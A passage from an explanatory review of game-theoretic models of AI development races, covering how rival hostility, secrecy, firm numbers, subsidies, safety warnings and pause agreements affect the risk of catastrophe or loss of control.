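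Friendlier rivals are still never worse off than hostile ones in this table, but their low risk is easier to raise, and a safety advance has to be larger before it helps them. Even after the full risk has fallen to 10 percent, the overall risk between the friendlier states is nearly three times its initial level.

Stafford and his co-authors give the example of autonomous weapons. Major powers have held back from weapons that choose their own targets, partly for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. If researchers made such weapons somewhat safer, governments might field them while substantial risks remained. The three suggest that researchers could sometimes wait to share safety results until these are good enough to cut the risk a great deal, or could work on making less powerful versions safer, so that states have a better alternative to the dangerous ones.

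A footnote in Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* gives a reason to doubt that total risk would rise. The app presents a related model by Stafford, Trager, Dafoe and two colleagues, in which companies also respond to safer methods by building more capable and riskier systems. This can cancel the benefit, but total risk rises only if the safety advance works equally well at all levels of performance and a particular formula determines the winner. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

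In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the rise in risk comes from sudden switches among three options, which are deploying one version, deploying the other, or deploying neither. A government with many intermediate versions to choose from would probably change course more gradually. It seems safer to expect competition to offset part of a safety advance than to expect the advance to backfire. In both models, though, small advances help most when competitors are already reckless, because those competitors can't become much more reckless in response.

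### What states know about each other

Governments often have only a rough idea of how advanced a rival is. Emery-Xu and colleagues study the effect of this uncertainty in a version of the static model where the state with the lower score can win by luck. If one state's score is higher by k, the odds in its favour are exp(mk) to 1, where m is decisiveness. When m is 0, both states are equally likely to win, and when m is very large, the state with the higher score almost always wins.

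Decisiveness matters most to states that know they are level. Suppose that both choose safety s and one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and winning instead of losing is worth es to it, so the cut gains it mεes/4. The cost is ε/2, because the state wins half the time and its own system is then more dangerous by ε. The two are equal when

s = 2/(me),

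up to a maximum of 1. The next table gives the resulting safety levels for several values of m. The second column shows how often a lead of 0.1 would win, which is the lead a state gets by giving up a tenth of total safety.

| Decisiveness (m) | A lead of 0.1 wins | Safety, enmity 1 | Safety, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 62% | 40% | 80% |
| 10 | 73% | 20% | 40% |
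| 50 | 99% | 4% | 8% |

When luck plays a large part, two bitter enemies that know they are evenly matched can both choose total safety, because cutting corners would hardly improve their chances of winning. A rival's identity has no effect on safety in the first row, but it starts to matter as the race becomes more decisive.

Openness does harm only in decisive races, because in others a state that learns its rival is level still has little reason to cut corners. With enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that private information is more dangerous than public information until m reaches about 6, and less dangerous above that. At that threshold, a lead of 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time.

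The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *AI race* lists the result of Armstrong and colleagues as an information hazard, a risk from spreading true information. Emery-Xu and colleagues agree that complete ignorance is safest, but no policy could achieve it, because a government normally has some idea of what its own laboratories can do. The practical choice is between secrecy and openness, and for that choice the warning from Armstrong and colleagues applies only to decisive races.

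In *Information in risky technology races*, a summary for general readers, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add that leading AI laboratories regularly published results on capabilities and still invested heavily in safety, contrary to the static model's prediction. They attribute this to uncertainty about which research would succeed. Low enmity would explain it equally well, because many of the researchers knew each other and no laboratory expected a competitor's success to be a catastrophe.

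Overestimating a rival can do a different kind of harm. Suppose a leader is 0.5 ahead of a laggard with enmity of 1, in a race where the higher score always wins. If the leader knows its lead, it can choose a safety level of 0.5. If it wrongly believes that the lead is only 0.1, it chooses 0.1 and gives up most of its precautions unnecessarily.

*Are you really in a race?* describes two American projects that began with a mistaken belief that a rival was ahead: the atomic bomb, built for fear of a German one, and the missile programme of the 1950s. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt about German research, later said that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." In both cases the rival was a hostile dictatorship, which may have made alarming estimates of its progress easier to believe. If so, a rival's identity can affect safety by changing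 how far ahead the rival seems to be, which would appear in the models as a mistake about capability.

Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles, hoping to convince the United States that it was too far behind to compete. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the boasts backfired because the Soviets offered no proof. A rival's claim to be ahead can discourage a competitor only if the competitor can check it.

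Their paper compares this episode with three others. After the Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite in October 1957, the United States, a close second, sped up its delayed programme and launched its own within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals, unaware of its progress, did not start programmes in response. Countries such as Argentina and Brazil, which were publicly far behind the nuclear powers, decided not to race. The four cases fit the model's predictions for small and large gaps, each with and without secrecy, but each combination has only one case, chosen as an illustration. Like the missile race, the other three cases are better evidence about speed than about precautions.

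Their account of the atomic bomb project is more relevant to safety. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists still published key results on fission. By 1942 the estimates were much narrower, and the American and British governments could forecast when a bomb would be ready. Spending rose to 0.4 percent of US output in 1944. The project went on to test a bomb although Edward Teller, one of its physicists, had feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In their interpretation, the race became more decisive and therefore more dangerous. But hostility also rose over the same years, as the United States entered the war against Germany in December 1941, so the history can't show whether decisiveness or hostility had the larger effect.

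Openness also helps when rivals can respond to each other over time. In the model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each of two competitors holds back because the other would start racing if it saw the first speed up. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a system internally and revealing it, during which a cheater can build a lead unseen. If safety research advances at half the top speed of development and the delay is six months, the cheater gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed development before its rival reacts. When the risk of disaster is very high, both hold back however long the delay. When it is low enough, both race even with no delay. When it is intermediate, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough.

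The model describes profit-seeking firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to competition between the United States and China. They suggest shortening the delay by letting outside evaluators follow a company's internal work. Two hostile governments would probably find that much harder to accept than two companies in one country would.

Seeing a rival's progress is different from acquiring its knowledge. In Stafford et al.'s model, a laggard at level 1 moves to level 2 if spies or hackers steal the leader's methods. If the laggard was hostile and already capable of winning, the theft makes the race safer, because the laggard no longer has to gamble on a technology it barely understands. If the laggard was too weak to compete, the theft may turn it into a serious contender and make the race more dangerous.

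A leader might want to share knowledge even with an enemy. In the first example, with enmity of 0.9, the leader expects a payoff of −0.51 if the laggard stays behind and −0.49 if it catches up at once. Sharing lowers the leader's chance of winning, but it reduces the risk of disaster from 41 to 7 percent. If enmity is above about 0.96, the leader minds losing so much that it prefers to keep its lead despite the higher risk. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager describe a more elaborate bargain, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, which matters when states have no common authority to punish violations.

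### What one number leaves out

The main versions of both models represent a rival's identity with a single number that is the same for both sides and never changes. Two states with the same knowledge run the same risk when they deploy the same version, so neither is more careless by nature. Visibility is a separate setting, so a modeller can make a bitter enemy fully transparent or an ally completely secret. Modellers can therefore study hostility separately from the secrecy and carelessness that often come with it.

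As in the static model with public information, the laggard's enmity is mainly what matters, though assuming that enmity is mutual obscures this. The laggard gambles roughly when 0.03e > 0.11(1 − e), where e is only its own enmity. A leader that feels friendly towards the laggard could therefore still face a reckless competitor.

The assumption that hostility is fixed is harder to defend in a model that runs over time. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state may threaten its rival with a new weapon or attack its banks with a cyberweapon, fail, and continue the race in the next period with enmity unchanged. A real attack would surely make the other side more hostile. In the first example, that could push enmity past 0.79 and turn a cautious laggard into a reckless one. Hostility can also fall, for instance after an agreement that both sides keep. Stafford and his co-authors suggest that building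 institutions for trust may be better than adjusting the gap between rivals.

In both models, each state also acts as a single decision-maker. Emery-Xu and colleagues let regimes differ in how much they mind a disaster, but neither model includes elections, rival ministries or companies with their own interests. In the United States, private companies build the leading AI systems, so a government that decided to wait would also have to make those companies wait.

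Finally, neither model allows a state to increase its total effort. In one, each state has a fixed chance of learning more in each period, and in the other, its capability is given from the start. But a government facing a hostile rival may spend more on the technology overall. If it doubles its budget from 100 to 200 and cuts the share for safety from 30 to 20 percent, its safety spending still rises from 30 to 40. Whether the result is safer depends on whether the extra safety work keeps up with the more powerful systems that the rest of the money buys.

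## Models of races between companies

Two differences suggest that companies should race more safely than states. A company that loses an AI race usually loses revenue, whereas a government may fear for its security, so on the enmity scale most companies should be much closer than hostile states to indifference about a rival's safe win. Companies in one country also answer to one government, which can enforce their promises. But in economists' models, even companies that feel no hostility can race so hard that they all expect to end up worse off.

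### How the number of firms affects safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which makes it more likely to finish first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but slows the firm down. In an earlier version, *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026), firms finish at random times, and the chance of disaster depends on the ratio of speed to safety at the firm that finishes first. A disaster inflicts a large loss on every firm. Otherwise, the firm that finishes first wins the prize.

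When the same pool of resources is split among more firms, each has less to spend and less influence over who wins, so each moves more slowly. But a firm's carelessness hurts it only if it wins, and it is less likely to win against more rivals. Each firm therefore has less reason to be careful, and total speed and the risk of disaster both rise.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a firm spends a share z of its resources on speed and, if it wins, causes a disaster with probability z. Each firm values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 0 and a disaster at −2, and discounts the future by 5 percent a year. If every firm spent all its resources on speed, AGI would take two years on average. In equilibrium, the firms choose as follows.

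| Number of firms | Share spent on speed (equals risk of disaster) | Each firm's expected payoff | Risk if every firm has ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.35 | 5% |
| 2 | 16% | 0.07 | 15% |
| 3 | 17% | −0.05 | 18% |
| 4 | 18% | −0.11 | 20% |
| 10 | 20% | −0.22 | 23% |

With three or more firms, each would be better off if nobody built AGI, yet all of them race. If one of three firms stopped while the others carried on as before, its expected payoff would fall from −0.05 to −0.19, because it would give up its chance of the prize and a disaster would still hurt it. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find the same kind of threshold. In the small version of their model, it is 2 + 1/D firms, where D is the harm from a disaster divided by the value of the prize. The threshold is four firms if D is 0.5 and 2.1 if D is 10.

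This may explain why some heads of AI companies call for regulation while spending billions on development. If all three firms in the example cut their speed share to 6 percent, each would expect a payoff of 0.07 instead of −0.05. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris (2026), his university's public policy school, that firms may support common rules not only out of public spirit but also because the rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

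More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they lower the risk below the critical market size and raise it above that size. In the small version, this happens because firms discount the future. Below the critical size, each firm expects to gain from AGI and gives up some safety to get it earlier. With ample resources, AGI will come soon anyway, so the firm can be more careful. Above the critical size, each firm expects to lose when AGI arrives and holds back partly to postpone that loss. It has less reason to hold back when resources are ample, because the loss is then near whatever it does. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk in an industry of two firms and lower it in an industry of four, though even ten times the resources changes the risk by only one or two percentage points in those two cases.

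Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, commitments and a cautious public competitor can each improve welfare in some environments. In the small version of the model, merging three firms into two with the same total resources lowers the risk from 17 to 16 percent and makes the race worth winning again. Dziuda suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

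A commitment to slow down works if it is convincing, because rivals then slow down too, though they may not slow down much. In the small version, one of three firms gains slightly by binding itself to a speed share of 15 percent. No firm would bind itself to 6 percent on its own, because its expected payoff would fall from −0.05 to −0.08 while its rivals' payoffs would rise to 0.04.

According to UChicago Harris, a government project that put safety first could also encourage private firms to be more careful. In the small version of the model, adding a public project that has the resources of one private firm and spends 5 percent of them on speed lowers the risk from 17 to 16 percent. The three private firms hardly change their behaviour, however, and the risk falls because the careful project sometimes wins.

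### One company's restraint and a rule for all

In Gan's model, a new laboratory brings its own computing power instead of taking a share of a fixed pool. Two laboratories devote 11 percent of their computing power to capability research, three devote 50 percent, and four devote 95 percent, the maximum possible. The risk of catastrophe is 53, 75 and 81 percent respectively. Gan chose the 50 percent figure and then set the market's reward for speed to match it, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate real risk. They also depend on the assumption that each laboratory contributes a smaller share of the danger as others join. If its contribution stays the same, laboratories may slow down as their number grows, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

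In the model, a single government that can bind all the competitors can reduce the risk much more than one laboratory can by slowing down alone. If one of three laboratories cuts its research to almost nothing, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. If a rule holds all three to that low level, the risk falls to 6 percent.

The White House accord of September 2026 contains no common rule on research. Its audits might make companies spend more on safety, but in Gan's model the companies would offset part of the benefit by racing faster. If every company raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, research would rise from 50 to 75 percent of computing power and the risk would still be 54 percent. Adding a common rule on research would bring the risk down to 4 percent.

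Competitors that agree to slow down might break competition law, and Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns. A government could remove this legal obstacle, but Gan's common rule covers only domestic laboratories.

### Copying whoever earns most

Companies may copy whatever has worked for others rather than calculate an equilibrium. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) study this possibility in *To regulate or not*, using an evolutionary model in which strategies spread through a population of 100 virtual developers that race one another in pairs.

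As in the earlier example of two companies, developers share an ordinary income at each step in proportion to their speed, and safe ones pay for their precautions. The race now takes W steps at the safe speed. An unsafe developer moves s times as fast, so it needs only W/s steps. The first to finish wins a prize B, and developers that finish together split it. A developer that always works unsafely has a probability p of a setback that destroys all its gains, and one that works unsafely half the time has half that risk. Inspectors may also detect unsafe work, and the developer then earns nothing for that step.

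Each developer follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the rival's previous move. From time to time, a developer compares its earnings with another's and may adopt the other's strategy. Under Han and colleagues' main settings, it does so half the time if the two developers earn the same and 73 percent of the time if the other earns 10 more. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random.

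Suppose the prize is 10,000, the race takes 100 steps and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast. The prize is then worth 100 per step, far more than the ordinary income of 4. Two safe developers get about 50 each per step. Without setbacks, an unsafe developer would get 150 per step against a safe rival and 75 against an unsafe one. It gets 150 against a safe rival because it takes the whole prize in two-thirds of the time. The table multiplies these amounts by the chance of avoiding a setback.

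| Chance of a setback | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Strategy that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 60 | Unsafe |
| 60% | 50 | 60 | 30 | Unsafe |
| 70% | 50 | 45 | 22.5 | Unsafe |
| 90% | 50 | 15 | 7.5 | Safe |

A safe developer earns almost nothing against an unsafe one. Everyone earns more when all developers are safe than when all are unsafe if p is above 1 − 1/s. Safety spreads only if it earns more than unsafe development against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires p to be above 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, the first condition is that 50 exceeds 75(1 − p), and the two thresholds for p are 33 and 78 percent.

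Regulation helps between the thresholds of 33 and 78 percent, where developers copy one another's unsafe practices and all earn less as a result. Above 78 percent it is unnecessary, because developers adopt safe practices without it. Below 33 percent it does harm in this model, because developers earn more when they all take the risk.

The advice changes when the race is very long. If it takes a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step, so which behaviour spreads depends on ordinary income. Suppose this income is 4 per step, precautions cost 1, inspectors detect half of all unsafe work and the chance of a setback is 10 percent. Two safe developers each earn 1 per step and two unsafe ones would each earn 1.35, but safe behaviour still spreads because inspections shift much of an unsafe developer's share to a safe rival. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should encourage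 risk-taking in such cases, for example by monitoring less.

That conclusion depends on the model's measure of welfare, which is the developers' average earnings. Han and colleagues also consider setbacks that harm other competitors, and their results for short races still hold, but the measure excludes everyone outside the race. If a setback also harmed customers or the public, regulation would be worthwhile at lower probabilities than these thresholds.

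More competitors make the short race harder to keep safe. Regulation helps under a wider range of conditions, and safety no longer spreads by itself under any, because a larger group is more likely to include one unsafe developer that wins. Unequal connections between developers make the race easier to keep safe. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers in a network where a few compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe work is much less common there than in a population where everyone competes with everyone, but it hardly declines on a regular grid, where all developers have the same number of competitors. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could therefore influence a whole industry through a few firms.

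Developers in this model can't base their choice of safety on who their rival is. The conditional strategy responds to how the rival behaves, which helps in long races but does little in short ones. If developers could choose based on the rival's identity, the row for 60 percent would be a prisoner's dilemma and the row for 70 percent a stag hunt, so a rival's reputation for care would make the race safer only at 70 percent. Laboratory experiments have since put people in versions of this race.

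### When one competitor is more careful

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model competitors that differ in how cautious they are. They ask which competitor a government or supplier should help with cheaper computing power if it wants a safe outcome.

Each competitor buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. One with twice its rival's performance wins two times out of three. Safety is the odds against causing a disaster, so a safety level of 4 means an 80 percent chance of avoiding one. The formulas are

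performance = BX<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup>, safety = AX<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup> × performance<sup>−θ</sup>,

where X<sub>p</sub> and X<sub>s</sub> are the amounts of computing power spent on each, A and B measure how productive that spending is, and α and β measure how strongly extra spending raises the result. The parameter θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance improves.

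If α and β are both 0.5 and a competitor doubles both kinds of spending, safety rises by 19 percent when θ is 0.5 but falls by 16 percent when θ is 1.5. Making computing power cheaper for everyone therefore lowers safety if θ is above α/β. A large enough subsidy to a single competitor always makes the outcome safe, because the others can't keep up and the recipient can concentrate on safety. This result assumes that companies value performance only for winning. A company that also wanted a better product for its own sake might not slow down.

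In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen and his co-authors call a competitor careful if it believes safety is hard to achieve, which in the model means it thinks A is low. In their main example, the careful competitor knows the true value of A and its rival believes in a higher one, so the rival overestimates how much safety its spending buys. The subsidy halves the price one of them pays for computing power. Subsidizing the careful competitor is reliably better only if the rival is extremely overconfident and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the rival is just somewhat overconfident, subsidizing the rival can be safer. If both competitors can cause a disaster, subsidizing the careful one is not guaranteed to be better, even when they differ greatly in caution.

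A competitor can also be more careful because a disaster would hurt it more. Jensen and his co-authors find that subsidising the less careful competitor is then often better. The careful one gives up less safety to keep pace, so it remains fairly safe even when its rival gets the subsidy. The researchers tested all these claims numerically for many parameter values but did not prove them in general.

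In this model, a rival's character affects safety even without hostility. If a government gives a domestic company a modest subsidy because it thinks a foreign one is careless, the subsidy could make a disaster more likely unless the two companies differ greatly in caution.

### When a safety warning speeds up a rival

A careful company may want to warn others about a danger it has found, but the warning can also reveal that it is ahead. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it limited access while defenders fixed them. The head of OpenAI called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding (2026) uses the episode to introduce a model of this problem in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, but notes that public records can't show whether the disclosure changed OpenAI's release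 schedule. Better evidence that news of progress can prompt a quick response comes from OpenAI, which reported starting a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

In Ding's model, a laboratory finds evidence of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish a warning, which would let defenders reduce the danger. The warning contains no technical details, but advanced laboratories are more likely to find such evidence, so a rival that sees the warning may conclude that it has fallen behind and speed up its own research. An advanced laboratory loses more than others when a rival speeds up, so it has more reason not to publish.

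In the main numerical example, 70 percent of laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and the rival wants to speed up if it thinks the chance that a laboratory issuing a warning is advanced is above 60 percent. If the rival sped up after every warning, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that it would no longer be worth speeding up after the remaining warnings. In equilibrium, it speeds up after 61 percent of warnings. Only 18 percent of the advanced laboratories and 28 percent of the others publish their evidence, so the rival is exactly 60 percent sure that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory.

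If the laboratory's only reward for a warning is a lower risk of an accident that would also hurt the laboratory itself, warnings make the industry safer on average, even though some speed up the rival, because the laboratory would not otherwise accept the disadvantages of issuing them. Outside rewards can make warnings harmful. In the example, raising the total benefit of reporting from 4 to 7 makes warnings more frequent, but the rival now speeds up after every one, and warnings slightly raise the risk of an accident instead of slightly lowering it. A confidential channel to defenders works better. When Ding adds one and keeps the benefit at 4, the rival speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large as without the channel.

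The rival's identity matters here through how much it wants to catch up. If catching up with an advanced laboratory were worth a fifth more to the rival, it would speed up after 89 percent of the laboratory's public warnings instead of 61 percent, and warnings would raise the risk of an accident. But if the laboratory were twice as averse to being caught, it would issue as many warnings as before and the rival would speed up half as often. As in the models of races between states, hostility is more dangerous in the competitor that is behind. This result holds only while the rival can still catch up, because a warning would discourage the rival if the laboratory's lead were too large.

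In Gan's model, if all laboratories publish their capability findings immediately, they slow to the pace a common rule would set, because nobody can get ahead. A warning, by contrast, reveals a lead without sharing the knowledge behind it, so it gives rivals a reason to hurry without helping them catch up.

### What hostility adds

In all of these models, a dangerous race can arise without hostility. Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita point out that when the competitors are countries, they may also speed up to stop a rival from winning. To see how much this motive adds in the small version of their model, suppose each competitor values a rival's safe win at −1 instead of 0, which doubles enmity from one-third to two-thirds, and everything else stays the same.

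| Number of competitors | Risk if a rival's safe win is worth 0 | Risk if it is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 22% |
| 3 | 17% | 26% |
| 10 | 20% | 32% |

Two hostile competitors run a higher risk than ten that only want the prize, though this comparison could reverse with different numbers. Hostility also does more harm when there are more competitors, because each then expects to lose more often. The effects of hostility and of the number of competitors are separate, and both could raise the risk in a race between hostile states that each contain several competing companies.

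As in the simple model of hostility, a rival's carelessness affects a competitor's best choice even without hostility. In the small version with two competitors and no hostility, a competitor's best speed share is 15 percent against a rival that chooses 15 percent, and 24 percent against a rival that chooses 50 percent. Hostility raises these figures to 19 and 29 percent. Better information about a foreign competitor's precautions could therefore change a company's behaviour even if the hostility remained.

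A government can change the number of its own AI companies, their resources and the rules they follow without first improving relations with other countries. In the models in this section, such changes could remove much of the risk. But these models mostly leave out foreign competitors, and a government that slows its own companies may help a hostile rival catch up.

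## Does it matter who wins a race to superintelligence?

The models of hostility take enmity as given. The argument for racing to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost all intellectual work, gives reasons why enmity should be high when the rival is an authoritarian state. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a related one that year in *Machines of Loving Grace*. It has four premises:

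1. Whoever builds superintelligence first will gain decisive power over everyone else.
2. This particular rival would use that power badly.
3. Racing makes the rival less likely to win.
4. The added risk of losing control of the AI is small enough to be worth taking.

Who the rival is matters most when judging the claim that it would misuse its power. Whether the rival is careless also affects how much risk racing adds.

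The conclusion depends on all four premises. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that someone can think American dominance would be good for the United States and still doubt that it is achievable, or that racing is the best way to get it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of power a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough to achieve complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that coming first would provide it. Superintelligence might defeat a country that had only today's AI, but a rival slightly behind the leader would have something nearly as good. The rival could also sabotage the leader's data centres or steal its system, since AI companies can't yet keep out the best-resourced intelligence services. Mateusz adds that much stronger countries often fail to impose their will on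 weaker ones, citing the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq.

These doubts are weaker if AI starts to speed up its own development, because a lead of a few months could then equal years of ordinary progress. But progress that fast would leave developers less time to learn how to control each new system.

Whether racing makes the rival less likely to win depends on how the rival responds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if one state races, its rival may conclude that it has to race too. Both would then take more risks, and this might not make either more likely to win.

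Aschenbrenner argued that a large lead could make AI safer, because the United States could use part of it for extra safety work at the critical moment. The leader in the simple model with public information also uses part of its lead for safety. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object that this works only if China doesn't attack as it falls behind and the American government wants to use its lead for safety.

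Another argument for speed is that researchers need advanced systems to learn how to control them, so slowing AI development would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to work with each generation before the next replaces it.

### How much risk is it worth taking to beat a rival?

Suppose a state values its own safe win at 1 and a loss of control at 0, no matter who built the system. It values a safe win by an ally at 0.8 (an enmity of 0.2) and one by an adversary at 0.1 (an enmity of 0.9). Racing would raise the state's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent. If nobody ever lost control, racing would raise its expected payoff from 0.9 to 0.96 against the ally and from 0.55 to 0.82 against the adversary.

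But racing also makes the winner more likely to lose control. The table shows the largest increase in that risk, in percentage points, that the state should accept.

| Chance of losing control without a race | To beat an ally | To beat an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 33 |
| 25% | 5 | 25 |
| 50% | 3 | 16 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 3.3 |

Facing the adversary justifies 27 more percentage points of added risk than facing the ally in the first row, but fewer than three more in the last. An uncontrolled system is equally bad whoever built it, so the rival's identity matters only if the winner keeps control. That becomes less likely as the risk rises. In every row, facing the adversary still justifies about five times as much added risk as facing the ally. If the rival responded by racing too and the state's chance of winning fell back to 50 percent, no added risk would be worth accepting against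 either.

In these figures, a loss of control is only slightly worse than an adversary's victory. If the state valued a loss of control at −4 instead of 0, the figures in the first row would fall to about 1 and 6 points. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warning that officials who can't accept falling behind might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. The three compare this with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

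### When a state should pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes every precaution, which slows it down, but its system is safe if it wins anyway.

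Four quantities determine the best choice:

- The capability gap is the leader's head start.
- The winner's advantage, W, is how much worse it is to lose safely than to win safely, from 0 to 1. It works like enmity.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, is how bad a loss of control is, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- Technical uncertainty, σ, determines how easily luck can overcome a head start.

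A safe win is therefore worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a loss of control is worth −C. Because C can be large, losing control can be far worse than losing to an enemy.

Racing multiplies a state's odds of beating a paused rival by exp(0.15/σ). When σ is 0.1, a state that races beats an equally capable rival that pauses 82 percent of the time. If the rival pauses, the state should pause too when

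C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1,

where L is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. Even if the rival races, the state should pause when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × L − 1.

For two equally capable states, L is 0.5. With σ at 0.1, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
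| 0.3 | Always | C above 2.0 |
| 0.7 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| 1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |

Suppose C is 4. Against an ally, with W at 0.3, the state should pause whatever the ally does. Against an enemy, with W at 1, the state's expected payoffs are as follows.

| | Enemy pauses | Enemy races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| State races | 0.20 | −0.18 |

The state should now pause only if it thinks the enemy is more than 31 percent likely to pause. If C were 10, the state should pause whichever rival it faced.

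Is China likely enough to pause? Rendall and colleagues find little sign in its public statements or behaviour that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that Roussel and colleagues cite for the opposing view, notes that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. Although this is a company's plan and not government policy, it shows that the government would have to restrain Chinese companies for China to pause.

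A capability gap gives the state that is behind more reason to take risks, as in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Suppose W is 1, C is 2, and the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both sides made the same choice. The leader should then pause and the laggard should race, whatever the other does. If C is 4 instead, both should pause.

Competitors are more cautious when luck plays a larger role, as they are in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. For two equally capable enemies, doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds from 1.6 to 0.8 and from 8.9 to 2.2.

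The model's assumptions favor pausing, since a state that pauses and wins runs no risk. Even when both states pause, one of them eventually wins, so the model doesn't quite represent a ban.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

With C at 4, the example of two enemies is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is best whatever the rival does. The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model. People who think a pause is impossible often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

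In the essay's model, a safe win brings a gain G, a loss of control does harm H, and the winner loses control with probability q. If neither state builds superintelligence, each gets 0. A state that builds it alone has an expected payoff of (1 − q)G − qH, which is negative if q is above G/(G + H). Above that threshold, each state prefers not to build if the other doesn't. If H is nine times G, the threshold is 10 percent.

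The formula compares building alone with nobody building. The rival doesn't win in either case, so the harm of losing to it doesn't appear in the formula. A more threatening rival therefore can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma in this model.

But the worse a rival's win would be for a state, the more the state may have to trust the rival before holding back. Suppose the chance of losing control is 20 percent, and losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good. If a safe win by the rival would do no harm, the state should hold back when it thinks the rival is more than 29 percent likely to do the same. That threshold rises to 44 percent if the rival's win would be as bad for the state as the state's own win would be good, and to 71 percent if it would be five times as bad.

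In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a rival's identity can change the type of game because either side could still win the race after a pause. The disagreement is therefore partly about what kind of agreement states would make. A lasting ban would remove the fear of losing for as long as both sides kept to it, but an agreement to develop superintelligence carefully would not.

Hunter Ash, a critic quoted in the essay, argues that deterrence can't work for superintelligence as it does for nuclear weapons, because a state that honoured a ban couldn't retaliate if its rival secretly built a superintelligence and switched it on. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 percent. The essay's formula gives a threshold of 50 percent only if losing control is no worse than winning is good, which few people would accept if losing control meant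 human extinction. Ash's point about secrecy is stronger, because a state that can't detect cheating has less reason to trust its rival.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also reject the prisoner's dilemma, but their numbers give weaker support. They assign each state a payoff of 3 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual racing. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner would gain decisive power, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. However, a state that holds back while its rival races gets 0, so racing is never worse than restraint and is better if the rival races. Their case for restraint therefore rests on their other claims, that racing provokes the rival and that cooperation has benefits of its own.

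### Racing at an expected loss

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, mutual restraint isn't an option because the race is already under way and each state assumes that if it doesn't deploy, its rival will.

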